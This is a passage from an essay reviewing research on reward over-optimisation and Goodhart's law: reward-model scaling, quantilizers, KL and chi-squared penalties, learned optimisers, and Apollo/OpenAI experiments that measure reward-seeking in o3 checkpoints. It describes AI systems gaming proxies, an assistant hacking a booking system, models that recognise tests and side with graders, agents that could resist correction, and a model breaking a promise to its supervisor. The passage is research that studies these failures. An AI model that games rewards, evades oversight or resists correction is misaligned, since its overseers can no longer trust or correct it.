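In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), returned to something Gao and colleagues had been unable to describe neatly, the effect of the amount of data behind a reward model. Their theory starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and reveal nothing about any other answer. If V follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most that any system can gain over its starting average is

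σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL the system may use and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer is relevant and K is large, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Extra KL beyond roughly ln(pM) can't raise this ceiling, so developers who optimise harder without collecting more data take on risk for little or no benefit.

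The test of this prediction used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, the highest V that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers grew in line with √(ln M), which accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation. This doesn't settle the exact form, because ln M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. Both curves flatten out early, so even huge amounts of extra data bring modest gains.

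The theory explains the ceiling better than it explains the fall. In the proof that the ceiling is roughly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of V given the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers V on average. A fall requires a reward model that estimates V less well than its data allow. Aouad and colleagues report how high V got but not how often it fell afterwards, and they kept the language model fixed. Their results therefore add a lot about the quality of U, but they don't bear on whether a more capable policy over-optimises more.

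### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, October 2026) uses a much newer policy than the GPT-3 models. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. U counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. V was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training, U rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while V stayed close to zero.

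Despite that flat line, the model mostly stopped giving answers. Before training, it answered 90% of the 320 test questions (50% right, 40% wrong), for an average V of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 11% (about 7% right, 4% wrong), for an average V of 0.03. Whether V collapsed or barely moved therefore depends on whether someone who asks a legal question is better off with no answer than with one that is right about half the time. The model was right on 66% of the questions it still answered, but with only about 35 answers this could be chance.

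Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal strategy under U. But under the proof's assumptions, a long, jargon-filled text scores equally well with or without an answer at the end, so U alone doesn't favor leaving the answer out. A length limit is the likelier cause of the missing answers. The model was instructed to put its answer last and could write at most 256 tokens (pieces of words). U rewarded texts longer than that, and the average response was 250 tokens long by the second half of training, so many responses may have been cut off before the answer.

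The study used one model and one training run, and its U was never approximately correct under any plausible reading of premise 2. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, with no sign of the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. One would expect this when U has almost nothing to do with V. Retesting the trained model with a longer limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or was being cut off, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that test to future work.

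## Ways to limit the damage

Engineers who can't specify the intended utility function V exactly have two broad ways to limit the damage when an agent strongly optimises an approximation, U. They can build the agent to treat U as uncertain evidence about V, or they can limit how hard it optimises U. Both approaches are meant to work without revising U between versions.

### Correcting scores for likely error

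The optimizer's curse has a standard remedy, which Smith and Winkler proposed along with the diagnosis. The decision maker starts with a prior, meaning a probability distribution over what the options are worth before anyone estimates them. She then moves each estimate towards the prior's average, and moves the noisier ones further. With bell curves the rule is

corrected estimate = m + s²/(s² + n²) × (estimate − m)

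where m is the average worth of the options, s is the spread of their true worth, and n is the typical size of the noise in the estimate.

In Arbital's example of ten actions, m is −5 and s is 15. The five good actions have a noise of 2, so their estimates keep 98% of their distance from the average. The five bad ones have a noise of 100 and keep about 2%. An estimate of 150 for a bad action falls to about −2, while an estimate of 10 for a good one falls only to 9.7. With the correction, the agent picks a good action almost every time, whereas before it picked a bad one nine times in ten.

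Arbital objects that the remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of the noise, and that a wide search will find any flaw in either. The flaw needn't be large. If the agent believes the noise on the bad actions is 20 when it is 100, it again picks a bad one almost four times in five.

The correction also leaves the ranking of options unchanged when every option is equally noisy and the errors follow a bell curve. The agent then chooses the same plan as it would have without the correction, but expects less from it.

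Doubt could help most when errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a plan's expected V rises with its score to a peak of about 1.4 at a score of about 2.4, then falls. An agent that accounted for this would pass over the plans that scored 28 or 134 and take one that scored about 2.4, however many plans it compared. An agent that assumed bell-curve errors would still take the plan with the highest score. An engineer who checks ordinary plans can't easily tell which kind of error she has, so she may well give the agent the wrong assumption.

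### Doubts that cancel out

An agent might instead be unsure which utility function is right. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that knows the proxy U and has a probability distribution over the gap between V and U. If the distribution is symmetric around zero, each gap is as likely as its opposite, so the gaps average zero. The expected value of V therefore equals U, and the agent maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts. On the estate, an agent might think the owner equally likely to value a unit of woodland at two units of wheat or to dislike it by the same amount. These possibilities cancel out, so the agent clears the trees.

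Designers usually know more than this about V. In Armstrong's example of a nail factory, U counts straight pieces of metal and V counts real nails. The mirror image of V is twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want to maximise. More generally, even designers who know nothing else about V may be confident that maximising U would be worse than some default policy. The agent can then discard every candidate for V under which maximising U would beat the default, and the remaining candidates no longer cancel out. Armstrong points out that this test becomes stricter as the agent becomes more powerful, because the gap between U and V then has to outweigh a larger rise in U.

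How much this helps depends on the candidates. Suppose each has the form wheat + c × woodland, with c equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. Leaving the estate alone is worth 10 + 40c, and maximising wheat is worth 50, so the agent can rule out every c below 1. The remaining values average 1.5. An agent that maximises wheat + 1.5 × woodland plants trees on the whole estate, which gives the owner a V of 7.07, exactly as bad as growing only wheat.

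Suppose the candidates have the form √wheat + c × √woodland. The same reasoning leaves values of c that average about 1.3, and the agent settles on 18 units of wheat and 32 of woodland, for a V of 9.9 out of a possible 10. So knowing that Goodhart's law applies can be very valuable or worthless, depending on whether the designers also knew that both goods have diminishing returns. A commenter on the essay similarly objects that without some knowledge of the gap's structure, the agent will find a different policy that exploits U. Armstrong agrees that the agent would need other information to find a good utility function.

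### Mixtures of imperfect utility functions

Demski is more sceptical. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he notes that an agent that averages over several candidate utility functions still maximises one function, their weighted average. If every candidate is slightly wrong, the average is presumably slightly wrong too. It may withstand more optimisation pressure than a single candidate, but that is no reason to expect it to withstand unlimited pressure.

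Demski accepts the defence that maximising expected value is by definition the best thing to do under uncertainty, provided the agent's probability distribution is right. But an agent is a small part of the world it has to model, and V may not be among the candidates, or may not exist. A weaker requirement is calibration, meaning that the agent's estimates are not predictably too high or too low. A calibrated agent that has often seen plans with a score of 5 turn out to be worth 3 will lower its estimates for such plans. This greatly reduces regressional effects but does little against extremal ones, because very high scores are rare and the agent has no record of how they turn out. Demski therefore withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional effect.

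Even if V is among the candidates, the agent may sacrifice it. If every candidate is scaled from 0 to 1 and V has a weight of 0.4, the agent will prefer an outcome that is worthless by V and perfect by all the others, which scores 0.6, to one that is perfect by V and worthless by the others, which scores 0.4. Only a weight above one half guarantees that the agent won't choose an outcome that is worthless by V. A commenter gives the example of an agent that thinks people are equally likely to want paperclips or staples. It makes only whichever is cheaper to produce.

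In a comment on the same essay, Armstrong replies that this worst case requires V to be roughly proportional to resources. If V drops steeply when something important runs out, even a small weight protects that thing. This holds in the estate example, though the protection can be weak. If the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to √wheat + √woodland and 0.9 to √wheat alone, it keeps half a unit of woodland out of 50, and V is 7.74 instead of 7.07. Demski hopes that plausible candidates overlap, since all of them have to fit the same evidence about people, so that an outcome can't easily be excellent by most of them and terrible by V. He doesn't think this is quite enough by itself.

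### Errors in the rule for learning V

If an agent is to be unsure about what people want (V), its designers have to specify what it is unsure about and what counts as evidence. Arbital therefore distinguishes V from T, the target that the designers formally define in the hope that it means V, and from U, the agent's current estimate of T. As the agent learns more, U approaches T. But learning doesn't reduce the difference between T and V, and strong optimisation of T favours outcomes where T is too high.

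In the entry's example, the designers define T in terms of what human brains want. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say as evidence about T and listens when they tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in full detail and becomes certain about T, which is highest when people are on heroin. People shouting "stop!" no longer give it any information about T, so it carries on.

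The protection disappears as the agent's beliefs improve, which is a serious difficulty for the whole approach. Designers could try to make the doubt permanent, but if no evidence can reduce it, a person shouting "stop!" can't reduce it either. An agent cautious enough to avoid every possible error in T might also never act, and Arbital predicts that programmers would end up switching off such caution in cases that looked safe.

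The definition of T usually includes a model of how people behave, and that model can be wrong. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks into the booking records and replaces someone else's name with hers. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

Suppose the system is uncertain whether the user minds hacking, and assumes that she sees everything it does. It might expect her to approve 90% of the time if she doesn't mind and 10% of the time if she does. Each thumbs-up then multiplies the odds that she doesn't mind by nine, and after five of them the odds have grown by a factor of almost 60,000. If the system instead modeled her as unable to see the hacking, her approval would be equally likely either way and the odds wouldn't change. The system starts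 with the right uncertainty but loses it because its model of the user is wrong.

Dragan lists other feedback that misleads in the same way. People may prefer answers that sound convincing to answers that are true, and someone with an addiction may approve of whatever feeds it. She still recommends that systems keep a full distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one. If people liked a few emojis, or a little persuasion, the system shouldn't conclude that they would like a lot. She thinks this approach handles misleading correlations in the feedback, but not systematic bias.

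She also considers asking a language model directly what people want, since it probably has that information. She finds this promising but unreliable for now. In her example, a model was asked whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy. It answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it didn't.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

The other approach is to assume that U is wrong in unknown ways and make the agent optimise it less. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a design of this kind by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, who called it a quantilizer. The announcement's motivating example is an AI that is given the task of making money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

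A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the distribution of trades that human traders would make. It ranks the possible trades by U and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each trade's chance proportional to how common it is in the base distribution. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the traders, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to trades they sometimes make.

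A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions, ranked by U, so it takes any particular action at most 1/q times as often as usual. The average harm that U fails to count is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary average. If ordinary trades do $1 of such harm on average and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's trades do at most $100 on average, even if every harmful trade scores very well. If the best 1% of trades earn $500 each, the quantilizer still gains at least $400 per trade on average after subtracting the harm. A maximiser has no such limit, because it might always choose the single most harmful trade.

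In the example of 10,000 plans with one badly over-rated plan, a 1% quantilizer picks at random from the top 100. It has a 1% chance of choosing the faulty plan, and its average V is about 9.9, compared with 0 for the maximiser. A larger search doesn't make a quantilizer more dangerous. With the heavy-tailed errors, its average V is about 0.75 whether it compares ten thousand plans or a million, while the maximiser's V falls from 0.2 to 0.04. The quantilizer is at a disadvantage when the errors are harmless, as with bell-curve errors, because a wider search keeps raising the maximiser's V but not the quantilizer's.

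The guarantee has conditions, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out. Let k be the average amount by which U over-rates ordinary actions. If U never under-rates an action, then

average V ≥ average U − k/q

and, as Taylor proved, no other strategy has a better guarantee. The formula also shows how knowledge about U could justify more optimisation. If better testing halves k, the engineer can halve q without increasing the possible loss. Demski finds this property appealing and expects any good answer to Goodhart's law to share it.

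A quantilizer's guarantee disappears if U can under-rate actions without limit, because enormous over-ratings and under-ratings can cancel in the average and leave k small. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. If U's over-ratings never exceed some amount c, a plain maximiser loses at most c, and a quantilizer's guarantee is worse than that of either the maximiser or imitation.

The bound also applies only to a single choice. If one ordinary trade in a hundred million causes a crash, a 1% quantilizer could cause a crash in one trade in a million. An agent making a million trades a day could therefore average one crash a day. If an agent quantilizes each step of a three-step plan separately, it can make a harmful sequence up to a million times as likely as usual. To avoid this, it has to rank whole plans instead, which requires a reliable estimate of which whole plans are ordinary.

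Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using people's recorded play as the base distribution. He ranked the recordings by a faulty proxy and trained networks to imitate the best ones. In one game, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards. The proxy was how far it leaned forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but only the 1% quantilizer in the hopping game beat plain imitation by much. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game of the three with a theoretical guarantee.

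These networks were small and only approximated true quantilizers. Nobody seems to have a good method for large systems, and how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

The KL penalty that chatbot developers often use is a related method. They train the model to maximise

average U − β × KL

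where β sets the size of the penalty. As with a quantilizer, the model should stay close to behaviour on which people have checked U. In Gao and colleagues' experiment such a penalty did no better than stopping early, but that result concerned one kind of reward model. Kwa and colleagues ask whether the penalty can work at all when errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the error on an answer from the original model exceeds x with probability 1/x³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A trained model that gives such answers one time in a hundred raises its average U by about 15, with a KL of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million, once in 100,000 times, its average U still rises by about 15, but the KL drops to 0.0003. V hardly changes, since almost every answer is the same as before. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of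 1, raising the average error by 15 would take a KL of more than 112.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. With heavy-tailed errors, some policy has an arbitrarily high average U and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no choice of β rules it out. If V and the errors are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalty does work, and the average V of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β shrinks.

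The theorem doesn't show that training would find the bad policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that U and KL would both become large, and that V might then rise too. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold KL fixed. When KL is fixed, a system can raise U more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

A designer can also cap U, so that no error is very large. This works in some Atari games, where researchers often limit each reward to between −1 and 1. It would be a bad idea for a trading agent, which would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

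The KL penalty would probably have stopped the exploit that Kwa and colleagues looked for in the reward models they measured. The highest-scoring text their search found was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13. This would raise average U by only about 0.02. The failure is a risk for future rewards with heavier tails. There is also reason to doubt that the KL penalty alone explains why current training works, since real errors are probably not independent of V.

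### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, derived from a definition of reward hacking. They begin with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A function U counts as a proxy if its correlation r with V is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for U has a lower V than the base policy. This definition excludes cases where U was never related to V and cases where the results are merely mediocre.

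From this they prove a lower limit on any policy's improvement over the base policy:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², uses the ratio of how often the new policy does each thing to how often the base policy does it. It is the average of that ratio over what the new policy does, minus 1. If r is 0.8, a policy that gains 1 standard deviation of U with a χ² of 1 gains at least half a standard deviation of V. With the same gain in U but a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so an improvement in V is not guaranteed.

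The χ² divergence increases much more than KL when behaviour that used to be extremely rare becomes more common. In the heavy-tailed example above, the first exploit has a KL of 0.15 and a χ² of about 100,000. The second has a KL of almost zero and a χ² of about 100 million. So a χ² penalty would prevent this kind of exploit, which a KL penalty fails to stop.

A standard KL penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation, while the penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. Giving a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin looks harmless at each step but gradually takes her blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

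They tested the penalty in five tasks, including three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. They changed the insulin task so that V measured the patient's health and U gave priority to cost. The table shows the median V over five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on V |
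|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

V ended up below the base policy's level in every task without a penalty, and above it in every task with the χ² penalty. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the χ² penalty captured about 85% of the improvement that training on V itself achieved. In the epidemic task it captured only about 11%, perhaps because the good policies there are very unlike the base policy. In the chatbot task, its result barely differed from the ordinary KL penalty's.

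These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each one at its best strength, and finding that strength requires measuring V. An engineer can use the theorem to choose a strength based on r, and can estimate r from a sample of ordinary behaviour. Estimating r is much easier than estimating the tail of the errors. However, the method is harder to implement, because it needs a second network to estimate χ² during training. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy beats the base policy, but developers can use it to check whether theirs does, provided their estimate of r is right.

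### Targets instead of maxima

Some researchers would drop maximisation altogether. In an aspiration-based design, the user gives the agent a target, and the agent looks for plans that should meet it. It then uses separate safety criteria to choose among them. An agent with a target of 25 units of wheat would clear 15 units of woodland and stop, which gives a V of 10.

The target has to be sensible, since an agent with a target of 50 would clear everything. The criteria matter too, because "at least 25" also allows a plan that produces 50. Critics add that a modest goal can still lead to conflict. An agent designed to make only a certain number of paperclips might stop people from interfering to make sure it reaches that number. Whether the design avoids this depends on the safety criteria, which also have to be approximately correct.

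### A limit for general-purpose systems

*Take Goodhart Seriously* proposes limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems as a matter of principle. It argues that nobody can write down V for such a system, so nobody can measure how the errors are distributed or find the point at which V starts to fall. If developers keep optimising, they may pass that point without noticing. According to the paper, the result would probably be worse than a drop in V, because a capable agent with the wrong goal has reasons to resist correction, and people might not be able to regain control. The paper suggests stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of models so that they can't be optimised beyond a certain level.

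The paper makes a good case for caution but doesn't specify where the limit should be. If the breaking point can't be located in advance, a safe distance from it can't be determined. It is also uncertain whether the harmful case is the plausible default, because that claim assumes errors with heavier tails than V, and the few measurements of reward models so far suggest light tails. Restricting the size of models may not limit over-optimisation either, since a larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

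The most common practical objection is that a limit reduces performance, so a competitor who ignores it will have the better product. In the earlier examples, if a developer stops at 100 plans while a rival compares a million, and the errors follow a bell curve, the developer gets a V of 1.8 and the rival gets 3.4. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the developer gets 0.9 and the rival gets 0.04. So a limit can be in a developer's own interest when the errors are heavy-tailed, but the developer can't easily tell which kind of errors it has.

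Competition makes it harder to limit optimisation. Customers often judge products by benchmarks and first impressions, themselves proxies, and a rival that optimises harder scores higher on U. The harm may also fall partly on people who aren't customers, as in a market crash. A developer acting alone therefore has little reason to accept a strict limit, and rules that bind every leading developer would probably work better. To write such rules, regulators would need a way to measure optimisation across different methods. KL divergence doesn't provide one, as Gao and colleagues showed when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling.

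## Whether trained networks have separate beliefs, planning and goals

Quantilizers, penalties and targets all change how an agent uses its proxy, U. They make most sense for an agent that has separate beliefs, planning and goals, and consults U every time it compares plans. Most advanced AI systems are neural networks that got their abilities from training. These networks contain billions of numbers, none of them labelled as a utility function. If premise 1 is false of these networks, it isn't obvious that they would exploit the errors in U at all.

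### What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning, U is the reward. Suppose a network has to decide whether to clear a plot of woodland, and a single adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p that it does:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

θ starts at 0, so p starts at 50%. Whenever the network clears a plot and the wheat brings a reward r, a simple training algorithm adjusts θ:

new θ = θ + r × (1 − p)

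If r is 1, three rewarded clearings raise p to 62%, then 71%, then 76%.

The reward r appears in the rule for adjusting θ but not in the formula for p, so if the engineers deleted the reward function after training, the network would clear plots exactly as often as before. A modular agent without its U could not rank plans. If the engineers changed U to count trees instead of wheat, the modular agent would start planting trees at once. After the same change to r, the network would keep clearing plots until further training changed θ.

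A real network has billions of adjustable numbers, and its choices depend on what it observes, but the reward plays the same role. The network might learn to compute something like U internally if that helped it earn reward. The training algorithm doesn't require this, because it strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, and many different computations could have led to it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, running right earns just as much reward as looking for the coin.

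Training selects networks for high reward, but the resulting network does not necessarily have reward as its goal. Evolution selected people's ancestors for having descendants, yet many people use contraception instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

### Heuristics in place of a utility function

In the AI Impacts interview, Shah objects to the classic argument because he thinks gradient descent gives a policy heuristics that tended to go with high reward during training. He thinks the policy then just executes those heuristics, without calculating which action would bring the most reward.

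A policy of this kind can fail differently from the classic agent, by misapplying a habit. Suppose training on the estate has produced the rule "clear any plot with dark soil". On another estate, where the dark soil is peat bog and grows no wheat, the policy clears the bog anyway. This lowers both U and V, and a modular agent with accurate beliefs would never have done it. Engineers are likely to notice the fault because the score gets worse.

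Shah suspected systems that don't divide neatly into goals and intelligence would be easier to correct, because people don't divide that way either, and they change what they pursue fairly often and seek power only some of the time. But he didn't offer this as an argument for safety, and he still thought people might slowly hand over the economy to AI systems and lose control of the future, even if no system had a clean utility function. A set of heuristics can also be very capable, since people are arguably nothing more than that and some plan decades ahead.

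A more radical argument is that reward is unlikely to become a network's main goal, even if the network understands its own training. For example, a robot's owner might press a button to reward it each time it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its habit of pressing buttons, but its training has given it no reason to want that. A robot that has come to care about collecting litter would expect to collect less of it afterwards, so it would leave the button alone.

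The argument is weaker for a robot that hits the button by accident early in training, or that is already thinking about reward when a reward arrives. The second case applies to language models, because they learn from text about AI systems and their rewards before any reinforcement learning. A thought like "what will the grader check?" can therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen it if it helps earn reward.

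### The cost of keeping the parts separate

Engineers have a practical reason to build systems that don't satisfy premise 1. An agent that can switch to any goal has to keep information that might matter to any goal and plan afresh for each decision. If a plan has 8 steps with 10 options at each, a planner that checks every sequence has to predict 100 million outcomes. A trained policy runs once per step without searching, because training has already stored the results of many past attempts in its weights.

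This efficiency makes the policy less flexible. A policy that learned to grow wheat may be useless for growing trees, and if its training never depended on birds, it may not represent them. Its model of the world and its skill at acting are then both fitted to one reward, so an engineer can't replace the reward and keep the rest.

The better side of this trade-off depends on how many tasks the system has to do. A company that needs a system for one narrow task will probably accept a fixed policy, while one that needs a system for thousands of tasks has a reason to pay for general knowledge and planning. So premise 1 is likely to hold to different degrees in different systems, and separate beliefs, planning and goals would be most useful in the general-purpose systems that worry people most.

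### Training as the optimiser

The classic argument doesn't need a planner inside the network, because the training process is itself an optimiser. It searches for networks that earn a high U, so it favours a network that exploits an error in U over one that doesn't, whatever either network computes internally. Pan and colleagues' larger network could learn to stop a car on the on-ramp without any internal concept of average speed. Gao and colleagues' language models over-optimised their reward models, although nobody showed that the language models contained a utility function.

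This is a strong reply to the claim that Goodhart's law applies only to explicit maximisers. But it changes what to expect, because the training process can reward only behaviour that occurs during training, and it stops optimising when training stops. The process also has no foresight of its own, so it can't pass up reward today to exploit a weakness in U next year.

A network can invent new exploits after training only by generalising from what it learned, and how it generalises depends on what it computes. Premise 1 therefore matters more for predicting what a capable network will do in situations that training didn't cover than for predicting which faults training will cause.

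### Networks that learn to plan

One older argument for premise 1 held that any sufficiently rational system must maximise expected utility, because theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it did. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, Shah and Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say they once drew conclusions about power-seeking from this argument but no longer do. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a robot does nothing but twitch, some function scores exactly those twitches highest. The theorems describe what an agent chooses and don't show whether it has a part that scores outcomes.

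Shlegeris gave a different reason to expect such a part, and Shah agreed with him. Shlegeris thought that if engineers search over very many programs, for instance by training a very large network, "you're going to end up finding something agent shaped", even if they weren't trying to build an agent.

In the AI Impacts interview, Shah illustrates this with a search for programs that play tic-tac-toe. The search at first finds rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square, completing your own line and blocking your opponent's. Eventually it may find minimax, a short algorithm that plays every possible continuation through to the end and picks a move that guarantees the best result. Minimax can't lose, so the search keeps it. The search and minimax are both optimisers, and researchers call the inner one, minimax, a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

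The two kinds of program also differ in how separate their parts are. To make minimax play to lose, a programmer only has to reverse the scores for winning and losing, but would have to rewrite the rules of thumb one by one. Minimax is much slower, though, because it has 255,168 possible games to search from an empty board, while the rules of thumb check eight lines.

Shah put the chance of a learned optimiser at roughly 70% if researchers build artificial general intelligence within two decades using something like current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is slow and simple, so its best way to solve many hard tasks may be to produce a network that does its own searching and learning. He expected the result to be a jumble of heuristics pointing in some direction, rather than something like minimax, and he thought nobody could neatly split it into objectives and intelligence.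 So his forecast supports the planner in premise 1 more than the separation of planning from goals.

A learned optimiser also need not pursue U. Call whatever it does pursue its learned goal, G. What the designers care about is how far G departs from V, and that difference has two parts:

G − V = (G − U) + (U − V)

The classic argument is about the difference between the specified utility function, U, and the intended one, V. Even a perfect U would leave a difference between U and the goal the network learned, G, because the network only had to behave well on the training examples. In the coin game, the network learned the wrong behaviour even though U was fine.

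### Designs that do have separate parts

Some systems, such as the best-of-n method that Gao and colleagues tested, satisfy all or much of premise 1 by design. The planner in best-of-n is a few lines of code that return the highest-scoring answer, so an engineer can replace the reward model and get different answers without retraining anything. The earlier results about comparing more plans apply directly to this method.

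*My AGI Threat Model* predicts that general AI will have a more ambitious design, with a world model, a planner, and a value function that judges how desirable each predicted result is. All three keep learning after release. A fourth part, written by the programmers, calculates rewards that gradually adjust the value function. The essay presents this design as an extension of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned world model, and as roughly how the human brain works. It also predicts something close to premise 3. Far more researchers work on the learning parts than on the reward, so the learning parts may become very powerful while the reward is still something like "get correct answers on these maths problems".

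In this design the planner maximises the value function, which is G, and the essay gives several reasons why G will differ from the reward:

- The rewards fit more than one goal. A penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying produce the same record if programmers can only penalise the lies they catch.
- The algorithm can credit the wrong cause. The essay compares this to a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she was in love, and turned out to be coming down with flu.
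- A means can become an end. If a programmer wants to stop climate change, an AI that is supposed to do what he wants may come to value stopping climate change for its own sake, and then resist him if he changes his mind.
- The agent's concepts can change. "Do what the programmer wants" is clear to an agent that thinks of him as having one consistent set of wishes, and much less clear once it learns that his wishes conflict.

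So a system can have all the parts that premise 1 describes and still not be the agent of the classic argument, because it maximises G rather than U, the function its designers wrote. Better planning and beliefs would help it exploit the errors in G. That could be worse than exploiting the errors in U, because the designers can read U.

### Goals that arrive as requests

Customers want general-purpose systems that will do whatever they ask, and building one saves a developer from having to build a new system for each goal. A user can change such a system's goal at any moment while its knowledge and skills stay the same, so developers have a commercial reason to build systems that fit premise 1. Chatbots already work like this to some extent, although probably only for goals reasonably similar to those in their training.

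Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, accepts that economic efficiency will probably push developers towards goal-directed systems. But he denies that intelligence requires goal-directedness, because an algorithm can select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. One of his alternatives is a system that interprets requests with common sense. If someone asks it to fetch coffee, it doesn't stop her from changing her mind just so it can finish the task, because it infers that she wouldn't want to be stopped. Shah suggests that such a system could follow human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values.

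If the system uses common sense in all of its reasoning, it may have no separate utility function for designers to get slightly wrong. Premise 2 would then fail along with premise 1. This would also answer the objection, from the section on better beliefs, that an agent can know what its owner wants without caring. In the system Shah describes, knowing what she meant is part of carrying out the request.

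Such a system is hard to get from training, which can only reward actions that look like common sense to whoever is grading them. In a comment under Shah's essay, the researcher Wei Dai also objects that goal-directed agents come with economic efficiency "for free", so competition may push safer designs back towards them. Shah replies that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, though he grants that developers might underestimate that chance or race ahead regardless. Researchers can test whether present networks pursue what their graders reward.

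### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Such a test is difficult because a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem by changing what models believed about the grader. A programming model that is trying to satisfy the grader should change its code when it gets new information about the grader, while one that acts from habit should change it little.

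The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, and trained the model to predict their text. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy of the model learned from one set, about 20 million tokens, and then wrote code for tasks that mentioned neither preference. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much more often the model used a style after training on documents in which the grader, rather than users, preferred it.

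The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often recognise that as a test, and one model chose the users' style on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. The researchers also always gave the grader and someone else conflicting preferences. In early trials without this conflict, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preference the models were following.

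To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. But on the three other sets of tasks, it indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Still, the result suggests that the method is better at comparing models than at measuring any one model in absolute terms.

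They then applied it to four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages, from the reinforcement learning of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

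In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but then can't finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

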